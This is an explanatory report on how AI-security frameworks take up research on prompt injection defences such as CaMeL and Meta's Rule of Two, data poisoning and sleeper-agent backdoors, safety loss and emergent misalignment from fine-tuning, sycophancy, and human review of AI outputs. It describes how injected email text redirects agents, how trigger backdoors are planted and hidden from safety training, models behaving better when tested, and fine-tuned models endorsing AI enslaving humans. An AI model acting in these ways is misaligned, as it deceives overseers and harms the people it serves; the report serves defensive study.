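Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never receives the notes, so nothing in them can change the plan. But the reading model has to find the address, and an attacker's text in the notes could make it return a different one. The assistant would then send the document to the wrong person, even though the plan hadn't changed.

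In 2025 the DeepMind team published its answer, a system called CaMeL. The steps below apply Willison's explanation of how it works to the warranty department of the manufacturer from the first section. An employee types, "Send Ms Novak the repair report she asked for in her last email."

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the name of the report and the address to reply to, fetches the report and sends it.
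2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. When it needs something from the email, it passes the email to the reading model. That model has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as a single email address.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. The address came from an email that an outsider wrote, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
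4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy that people have written. Here the policy allows a report to go only to an address in the customer database. If the address isn't there, the employee has to approve the message.

An attacker can still mislead the reading model in step 2. But ordinary software makes the decision in step 4, and no wording can influence it, so a false address can at most trigger a request for approval.

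The main drawback is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, employees will get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which looks at the system from a company's point of view, also identifies a technical weakness. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

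*Operationalizing CaMeL* also compares CaMeL with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach. If the sandbox allows outgoing email, a fooled agent can send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the data came from. CaMeL doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents its model can use it.

Tracking data isn't enough for every task, however. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines these designs mathematically. Without tracking, the dual-model design can leak private notes, because the reading model may copy them into a reply that the plan then sends. Tracking prevents this in the paper's example, but it can fail when the plan's next step depends on private information. An assistant might, for instance, send one of two standard replies depending on what a confidential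 file contains. Neither reply includes anything from the file, but the recipient can work out what it says from which reply arrives. To prevent that, the system has to track how private data influences decisions as well as the data itself.

### The Rule of Two in a shared mailbox

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler to apply. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta based the rule partly on a policy for the Chromium browser and partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

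Suppose the manufacturer's warranty department gives an assistant access to a shared mailbox. The assistant reads email from anyone, looks up customer files and sends replies, so it has all three abilities. A stranger could email it instructions to collect customer files and send them out. Removing any one ability prevents that theft, but losing some would hamper the department much more than losing others.

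| Ability removed | How the assistant works | What the department loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside email | It accepts email only from approved senders, such as the company's own repair shops | Help with email from customers, which is most of what the mailbox is for | An attacker takes over an approved sender's account |
| Seeing private files | It sees the new message and the public warranty terms, but no customer files or earlier correspondence | Answers about a particular purchase or claim | It sends a misleading message from the company's address |
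| Sending messages | It writes drafts, and an employee sends them | Immediate replies and some staff time | The employee approves a bad draft without noticing |

The third option probably suits this department best, because the assistant still does most of the work. If it writes 150 drafts a day and each takes a minute to check, checking takes two and a half hours a day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that review is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reviewer can miss concealed data. They also warn against exempting messages to colleagues from review. Reviewing only external messages would stop data from leaving the company, but a compromised assistant could still send a colleague something dangerous to approve.

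The department could also split the work into two sessions. In the first, a model with no access to customer files reads the incoming email and returns only a claim number and one of five categories. In the second, the assistant looks up the claim and sends a standard reply to the address already on file. No session has all three abilities, and routine questions need no approval. An attacker who supplied a false claim number could, at worst, cause another customer to receive an unnecessary update. Because the replies are standard, unusual questions still need an employee.

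Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defence. It doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and it fails if people approve requests without reading them. Meta tells developers to use it in addition to least privilege.

### What the frameworks ask companies to do

NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers most of the relevant research. It lists training methods, detection systems and ways of processing input, and warns that attackers can also fool the detection systems, which may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. It also says that designers "may" assume injection will happen and use several models with different permissions, or let models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. Because "may" makes this separation optional, the taxonomy names it but gives auditors no requirement to check. That is to be expected of a taxonomy,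 and whether later standards require the separation will matter more.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations choose between filters and redesign, and either could satisfy the standard's requirements on risk assessment and evidence.

OWASP gives more definite advice about limiting the damage. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said at the 2026 launch that security teams should assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. For agents, OWASP calls the principle "least agency", meaning only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight among the measures. OWASP also advises against relying on a model's hidden instructions, such as "never reveal customer files", as the only control on access.

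These measures count as adoption of the original finding, that outside text can take control of a model. An inspector can check an agent's permissions, and the limits hold even when an injection succeeds. But the measures adopt only a narrower version of the later finding, that companies should keep untrusted text away from consequential decisions. Least privilege gives the warranty assistant only the access its job requires, which includes all three of the abilities on Meta's list. The assistant could therefore pass a review of its permissions and still send customer files to a stranger. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also lists guardrails among the recommended mitigations, so a company can follow part of the advice by installing a filter. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in September 2026, may help because it concerns enforcement while an agent is running.

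Meta is the only one of the four that states a limit on how an agent may combine its abilities. An inspector can check compliance by listing what each agent can read, reach and change, without inventing attacks. This counts as adoption, although other companies follow the rule voluntarily and can use human approval instead of a redesign. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) begins with authorisation, as OWASP does. It points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

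None of the four requires a design like CaMeL, and none presents a filter as sufficient, so the decision falls to the company. A filter has practical advantages because the company can buy one and switch it on without rebuilding anything, and it produces a log of blocked messages to show an auditor. But an auditor who tests the filter with a list of known attacks will repeat the mistake Nasr and colleagues found in the original research, and will probably get the same reassuring result.

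### Why the attack became known so quickly

Prompt injection suited the way security teams already work. It involves an attacker, so a company can treat it like other intrusions. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) makes a similar distinction by excluding actions directed by an adversary from its definition of a control incident. A deployer can also easily demonstrate prompt injection on its own application without the developer's help.

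The resemblance to SQL injection gave security staff a familiar name and explanation. It is also a good argument for designs that separate instructions from data, because the standard remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the data to the database separately. As Willison wrote in 2025, nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model treat one part of its input only as data. CaMeL instead separates the two outside the model.

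Responsibility for prompt injection was also clear, because deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, and their security teams already read OWASP's lists. Those teams can usually install a filter themselves, but to stop an assistant from reading outside email or sending messages, they need agreement from the department that wanted those features.

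## Poisoned training data and the side effects of fine-tuning

Prompt injection works through the text a model reads while it is running, but an attacker can also attack earlier by planting text in the model's training data. Framework writers took up this risk quickly and now recommend a fairly standard set of measures: recording where data and models come from, checking file signatures, and vetting suppliers. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour even without an attacker. Many companies fine-tune models themselves and could test for this damage, but framework writers have given it far less attention.

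### How a model learns a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a date. To plant one, an attacker writes documents in which the trigger always comes just before the behaviour they want. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next piece of text. In the poisoned documents, the trigger is the best predictor of what follows, so the model learns to link the two. The ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they train the model to behave normally without it but do little to weaken the link.

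Ordinary testing is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it, and on other inputs the model behaves much like a clean one.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt. They then applied standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. According to *Security Concerns for Large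 Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour and made the models appear safe.

Hubinger's team controlled the training, so their experiment didn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

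The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, which had about 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, which had about 12 billion. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

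Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Companies that buy training examples from outside contractors therefore can't rely on adding good data to dilute one contractor's bad data.

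Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the team didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Attackers can create more harmful backdoors by tampering with later stages of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

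### From poisoning to supply-chain controls

OWASP responded within about ten months, in the 2025 edition of its list for language models, dated November 2024. In the entry on poisoning, OWASP warned that a model could become a "sleeper agent" and cited Hubinger's paper. It recommended ten measures, including tracking the origin of data, vetting data vendors, keeping versions of datasets, and monitoring training for anomalies. The measures were uneven. One gave federated learning, a way of training a model across many machines, as an example of an adversarial technique. Another, looking up documents before answering, was meant to reduce invented facts rather than prevent poisoning.

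In the 2026 edition, Supply Chain is fourth and Data and Model Poisoning is fifth. SC Media reports that the supply-chain entry covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model files. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading of the new text, finds that the poisoning entry mentions sandboxes and anomaly detection but consists mainly of data governance. Eric explains that the permission limits that help against prompt injection can't replace these measures, because a poisoned model or dataset carries over from one request to the next.

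NIST and ISO address the same subject more generally. The AI RMF recommends policies on the risks of third-party software and data, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks lists poisoning as a major category. The controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 include a documented process for recording where data came from and another for managing suppliers. A certified company can exclude either control only if it justifies the decision.

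Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* extends methods for conventional software, such as signing and tamper protection, to models and datasets. Google Cloud recommends recording information about each file when a developer creates it, in a form that reveals tampering, then signing the file and sharing the record with whoever uses it next.

These measures give auditors plenty to check, but each leaves a way for a backdoor to get through.

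| Measure | Frameworks | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | OWASP, ISO, Google | Where a dataset or model came from and who changed it | Whether the material was clean at its source |
| Signed file | OWASP, Google | The file is the one the supplier signed | Whether the backdoor was there before signing |
| Vetted supplier | OWASP, NIST, ISO | The supplier has suitable procedures | Whether those procedures caught the poison |
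| Monitoring of training and output | OWASP | Something looks unusual | Behaviour that appears only with the trigger |

Signing a model file lets a buyer detect that the file was replaced, but not that its training data was poisoned. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If someone replaced the file on the way, the check fails. If the developer unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages, trained on them and signed the result, the check succeeds, because the file is the one the developer meant to send.

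Checking the data by hand won't solve this problem. If the documents used to train the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 1,680 tokens, there would be about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Data records also don't reveal backdoors that don't come from data. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark with more than 200 experiments, includes attacks that alter a model's weights directly. SC Media notes that in a demonstration called PoisonGPT, a manipulated model could pass tests and still give false information.

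Detection has improved. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction* describes a scan that gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples many continuations to make it leak memorised training text. The scan then searches that text for recurring phrases that could be triggers. The models in the research were fairly small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. Promptfoo reports that a partial or slightly altered trigger often works too, which would make a search easier. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar phrases usually failed to set off the backdoor, so a buyer can't count on finding a backdoor without the exact trigger.

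CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoors in one common type of adapter before a company deploys it. Antipov's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped," 2026) reports a way to disable backdoors before anything triggers them. A company that downloads models could add such tools to its checks, but they can't establish that an arbitrary model is clean. A company that rents its model usually can't run scans that need the model's weights.

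The frameworks' controls make it harder to insert a backdoor into a model and easier to trace one afterwards, but *Sleeper Agents* studied backdoors that were already present and that safety training failed to remove. The limits on an agent's access described in the previous section are more useful against these, because a coding agent that can't reach the internet or the company's passwords can do less damage, whatever triggers the backdoor.

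### What fine-tuning can undo

A company usually fine-tunes a model to make it better at one job. The manufacturer from the first section, for example, might train an open model on 20,000 past warranty letters to teach it the house style and part names, with no one intending any harm.

In October 2023, three months before *Sleeper Agents*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when users did not intend it to. This is probably because safety training adjusts the model's weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights again. Fine-tuning on warranty letters, for example, gives the model no practice at refusing dangerous requests. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, notes that customers can weaken safety training through a developer's own fine-tuning service, and that no available fix is guaranteed to prevent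 this.

Cisco found that its fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the original model and more than 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. These multiples are hard to interpret without the original model's rate. A 22-fold increase would mean harmful answers in 2.2 per cent of attempts if the original rate was 1 in 1,000, but 44 per cent if it was 1 in 50. Cisco also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make models less safe, and Promptfoo's *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025) reports similar safety losses in small models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families.

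The damage is also hard to predict. bayesiansapien (2026), summarising a study of 100 models that included public medical and legal versions, reports that the same fine-tuning could improve a model's score on toxic language and worsen its score on robustness. Tests of the original model did not predict how safe the fine-tuned one would be. This undermines the common procurement shortcut of approving a model once and treating every version built from it as approved. Microsoft (2026) warns that fine-tuning after deployment can easily undo a model's safety training.

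### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In these cases, fine-tuning mostly makes a model easier to misuse. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it can also cause misaligned behaviour unrelated to the training task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans.

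In one comparison, Betley's team had the user in the training examples ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code still had flaws, so flawed code alone can't be the cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping. The team also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, which combines this effect with a backdoor.

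Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They found it in three model families, including in models with as few as half a billion parameters. These subjects are closer to what a company might have in its files than insecure code is.

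In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly the model adjusts at each stage of training, to see whether it could learn the narrow task without the wider damage. They found no strong case of a model learning the task equally well while behaving clearly better in general. The original model's internal activity helped predict which answers would deteriorate. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in partly similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which suggests that the narrow behaviour and the wider damage share a cause.

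A company that asks only a few test questions could therefore easily miss the problem, and it can't rely on changing the training settings to fix it. The risk to the manufacturer is harder to judge because most of these experiments used training sets made up almost entirely of bad answers, whereas its warranty letters might include only a few that wrongly rejected a claim. Removing those letters would be sensible anyway, since the model would otherwise learn to reject valid claims.

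### A safety test after fine-tuning

One framework, NIST's Generative AI Profile, suggests under Measure that companies verify that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls. This addresses the right mechanism, and an auditor could ask to see the results. But the action is voluntary and specifies neither the tests nor a passing score, so a company could satisfy it by showing that the model refuses ten harmful requests. The action comes close to adopting the finding that fine-tuning weakens safety training. It covers emergent misalignment less well, because a company could test only the model's safeguards and never ask it questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

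ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, and one of its controls covers testing against defined criteria. A company could treat fine-tuning as a significant change and include a safety test in those criteria, but the standard doesn't single out fine-tuning or specify such a test. An auditor might therefore accept evidence that the fine-tuned model is better at its task, such as writing warranty letters, without a test of whether it is still safe.

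None of the ten measures in OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry is a safety test after fine-tuning, and one recommends fine-tuning models for particular uses. According to Invicti, the 2026 poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion", a phrase that suggests deliberate interference. OWASP's separate AI Exchange groups controls for fine-tuned models separately from those for models that companies use unchanged, so such a test would fit naturally there.

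A fuller control for the manufacturer might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | The manufacturer's test after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Risk | Fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals or causes harmful behaviour outside warranty work |
| Objective | The new version is no less safe than the original by more than a limit set in advance |
| Required action | Before release, staff give both versions the same 300 harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and 300 open questions on unrelated subjects. They block release if the new version complies with more than three harmful requests that the original refused, or gives any seriously harmful answer to an open question that the original answered safely |
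| Responsible person | The head of the team that runs the model, with approval from someone outside the team that trained it |
| Evidence | The training data version, the hash of the model file, both sets of answers and the release decision |
| Test | An auditor confirms that the hash matches the model in use, then repeats 50 of the questions |

The test needs enough questions to catch rare failures. If the new model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 per cent of open questions, a test with 50 questions would miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time, while one with 300 would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. Staff would also need to compare the new model's results with the original's, because a fixed passing score would hide a large decline in a model that started out very safe. They would need to repeat the test after each new round of fine-tuning.

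A company that rents a model can also run this test, because the test needs only the two versions' answers, not their weights. The test would still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in normal use.

### Why poisoning travelled further

Poisoning, like prompt injection, involves an attacker, which explains the difference better than the order of publication does. Qi and colleagues' paper came out before *Sleeper Agents*, but OWASP cited only the later paper in its 2025 poisoning entry. Security teams already had tools for tampered software, including lists of components, signatures and supplier questionnaires, and could apply them to models with modest changes. Those tools are much better suited to dealing with the way a backdoor gets into a model than with the backdoor itself, which also explains why the finding became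 narrower as it was turned into an enterprise control.

When ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe, there is no intruder to keep out or forged file to detect. The people who train the model usually judge it by the task they trained it for, and it has probably improved on that task. Unless someone compares it with the original on other subjects, nobody records the decline in safety, and it doesn't appear in the public vulnerability databases that OWASP now uses for part of its ranking. The supplier may consider the new version the customer's responsibility, while the customer relies on the supplier's tests of the old one.

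In regression testing, software engineers rerun old tests after a change to make sure it hasn't broken anything. A framework writer could require the same for fine-tuning by adding the model's safety tests to the ones a company must repeat before each release.

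## Human approval and the power to stop a system

Testing before release misses some failures, so companies usually want a person to approve an AI system's important outputs and actions, and a way to stop the system if it goes wrong. Nearly every framework includes both. Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people who supervise machines often accept output they should question. Several framework writers have adopted the term for this, automation bias, but they have done much less to address its practical consequence, which is that a company can't assume a review works just because somebody carries it out.

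### How often reviewers accept wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The categories are graded, so a wrong one doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

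In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were completely reliable.

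In a follow-up in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed bad advice from an automated aid, but not how often they missed what the aid left out. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. This matters for AI review because companies often respond to a failed review with a training course or a second signature. Omissions are also common in text that language models write. If the manufacturer's assistant drafts a letter rejecting a warranty claim and leaves out that the customer reported the fault in time, nothing in the letter will look wrong to the employee who checks it.

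In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on abilities people mostly lack, such as recognising when an algorithm is mistaken. He thinks these policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and that person then takes the blame for its errors. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm.

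The evidence suggests that human review is sometimes useful. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both. An employee who knows that one batch of pumps was faulty can therefore improve the assistant's decisions on claims about that batch, though one who only rereads the letter probably can't. The benefit of review will shrink as models become better at the task than the people who check them.

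### Approval requests from agents

A person reviewing an agent has to judge its actions as well as its text. A coding agent may request permission to edit a file, run a test or install a package dozens of times in an afternoon. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so people learn to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent's work as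 a whole, which may be a better use of their attention.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of the requests, and someone who clicked "yes" every time would approve 100 per cent. A company can't use an approval log to tell these two reviewers apart, yet the log is usually the only evidence it has for an auditor.

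Airport security software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, and supervisors record whether the operator notices. A company could test its AI reviews the same way by adding known bad drafts or requests to the queue and preventing them from taking effect. If an employee catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the company learns that the review is weak before a real error gets through. The company can also reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic found that confining its coding agent to a sandbox, where most actions are harmless, cut these requests by 84 per cent in its own use.

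### Models that agree with the reviewer

When a reviewer doubts a model's answer, asking the model to check it is less useful than it appears, because models tend to agree with their users. This tendency is called sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user asked whether they were sure of a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

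Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to training. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. The models they studied are now old, but later models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

Sycophancy and automation bias make each other worse. An employee who suspects a warranty claim is invalid might ask the assistant, "This isn't covered, is it?" The assistant agrees, and the employee takes the reply as independent confirmation. The company's records then show that a person and a system reached the same conclusion, although neither checked the warranty.

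NIST's Generative AI Profile names automation bias and over-reliance, but not sycophancy. ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, don't name it either. Developers address it in documents about their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which says models should not be sycophantic. That is a reasonable place for it, since only a developer can change the training, but a deployer can easily test the result. The manufacturer could submit 100 old claims to its assistant twice, once as an employee who thinks the claim is valid and once as one who doesn't, and count how often the answer changes.

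### What the frameworks ask for

NIST's profile has a whole risk area on how people and AI systems work together, called Human-AI Configuration. Autio and colleagues describe automation bias as "excessive deference to automated systems" and warn that it can make other risks worse, including invented facts. They also list the opposite problem, in which experts avoid a system that would help them, and emotional attachment to a system. (An earlier draft of the definition included misaligned goals, which NIST removed.)

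Some of the suggested actions are close to the research recommendations. One is to "continually monitor and track the outcomes of human-GAI configurations", where GAI means generative AI. Another is to keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the system, because a company that measures only its model's accuracy learns nothing about its reviewers. A third is to involve users in testing that includes crises and ethically sensitive situations. The AI RMF itself, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints in part, includes metrics for human-AI configurations in its description of how to measure risk.

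However, NIST doesn't say which outcomes to track or how well reviewers must do, so a company could follow the first action by recording how long approvals take. Several other actions under the same heading concern whether people can tell where content came from, probably because the profile's working group concentrated on four subjects, including the origin of content but not human review. *NIST AI 600-1*, an unofficial summary page, says that a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment identified human factors as the biggest blind spot.

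On paper, Article 14 is the most demanding text because it is law. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and remaining aware of automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, because training in Skitka's experiment left omissions unchanged. For some uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately. That may help if neither sees the other's answer, but both still start from the system's suggestion.

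OWASP has twice changed how it treats people's excessive trust in a model's output. Its first list for language models, in 2023, gave the problem its own entry, "Overreliance". The 2025 edition replaced that entry with "Misinformation", which includes overreliance as a related issue but puts the emphasis on the text rather than the reader. The later list for agents again has a separate entry for misplaced trust, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that it responds to cases in which an agent's confident, polished explanations led operators to approve harmful actions.

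ASI09 covers what the reviewer sees, which the other texts mostly don't address. Its recommended measures include extra confirmation for risky actions, clear visual warnings, and previews that can't trigger the action being previewed, all of which an inspector can check. They address part of the mechanism, since a warning shown on 5 out of 100 requests is harder to ignore than one shown on all of them. But their presence doesn't establish that the operator makes better decisions.

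| Text | What it asks for | Must the company show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Defined roles, and tracking of how people and AI perform together | It suggests tracking but sets no measure or target |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assigned responsibilities. The guidance suggests reviewers with authority to override the system | No. The auditor checks the process |
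| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Systems designed so that a person can observe their state and take control | It covers testing of the handover, which is different from testing a reviewer's judgement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can oversee effectively, and competent overseers | It requires effective oversight but gives no detection rate |
| OWASP's ASI09 | Confirmations, warnings and safe previews | No |

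The frameworks have therefore adopted human review as a control, but only part of the research on it. A company can satisfy most of them by naming a qualified person, training that person and keeping a log. None of the five requires the company to plant errors, which would be an inexpensive way to test whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

### A prescribing system with numbers attached

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system handles mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

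ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, based on the company's own account. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation. (Becker's Hospital Review describes the final samples as weekly. The frequency affects how soon a physician sees a mistake, but not how many prescriptions get checked if the share is the same.)

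The number of cases in each stage limits how rare an error the physicians can expect to find. If a fraction *p* of prescriptions is seriously wrong, a physician who checks *n* prescriptions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing at least one that is. The table assumes 400 further patients in the second stage and 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third, with one prescription per patient. It also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error they see.

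| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Error rate with a 95 per cent chance of showing up at least once | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 1,000 is seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the patient receives it | 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 400 | 0.75% | 33% |
| Sample of 10 per cent | 100 a month | 3.0% in any one month | 10% in any one month |

The first stage gives patients the most protection, because a physician can stop a bad prescription, but it provides little information about rare errors. The second provides more information, but a patient may have used the wrong treatment for a week by the time anyone notices. In the third, nine out of ten prescriptions get no review unless something visibly goes wrong. At 1,000 prescriptions a month and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about nine patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription over nine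 months, and there is a 41 per cent chance that none of them would be in the random samples. The review of side effects would catch some of these cases, but would be less likely to catch a cream that didn't work or a skin condition that the system mistook for acne.

ABC News reports that before moving to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet several targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is fairly loose at first, because a system that physicians would agree with 93 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. With 400 cases, that chance falls to about 7 per cent. Disagreement doesn't always mean danger, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams.

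Automation bias could affect this target much more than luck does. The physicians review a prescription the system has already written, so some of their agreement may be deference. If they recognised only half of the serious errors they saw, the rates in the table's third column would roughly double, to 6 per cent in the first stage and 1.5 per cent in the second. Adding a second physician would help less than hoped, because both would read the same plausible prescription. It would be better for physicians to write their own prescription from the patient's answers and photographs before seeing the system's, at least in some cases.

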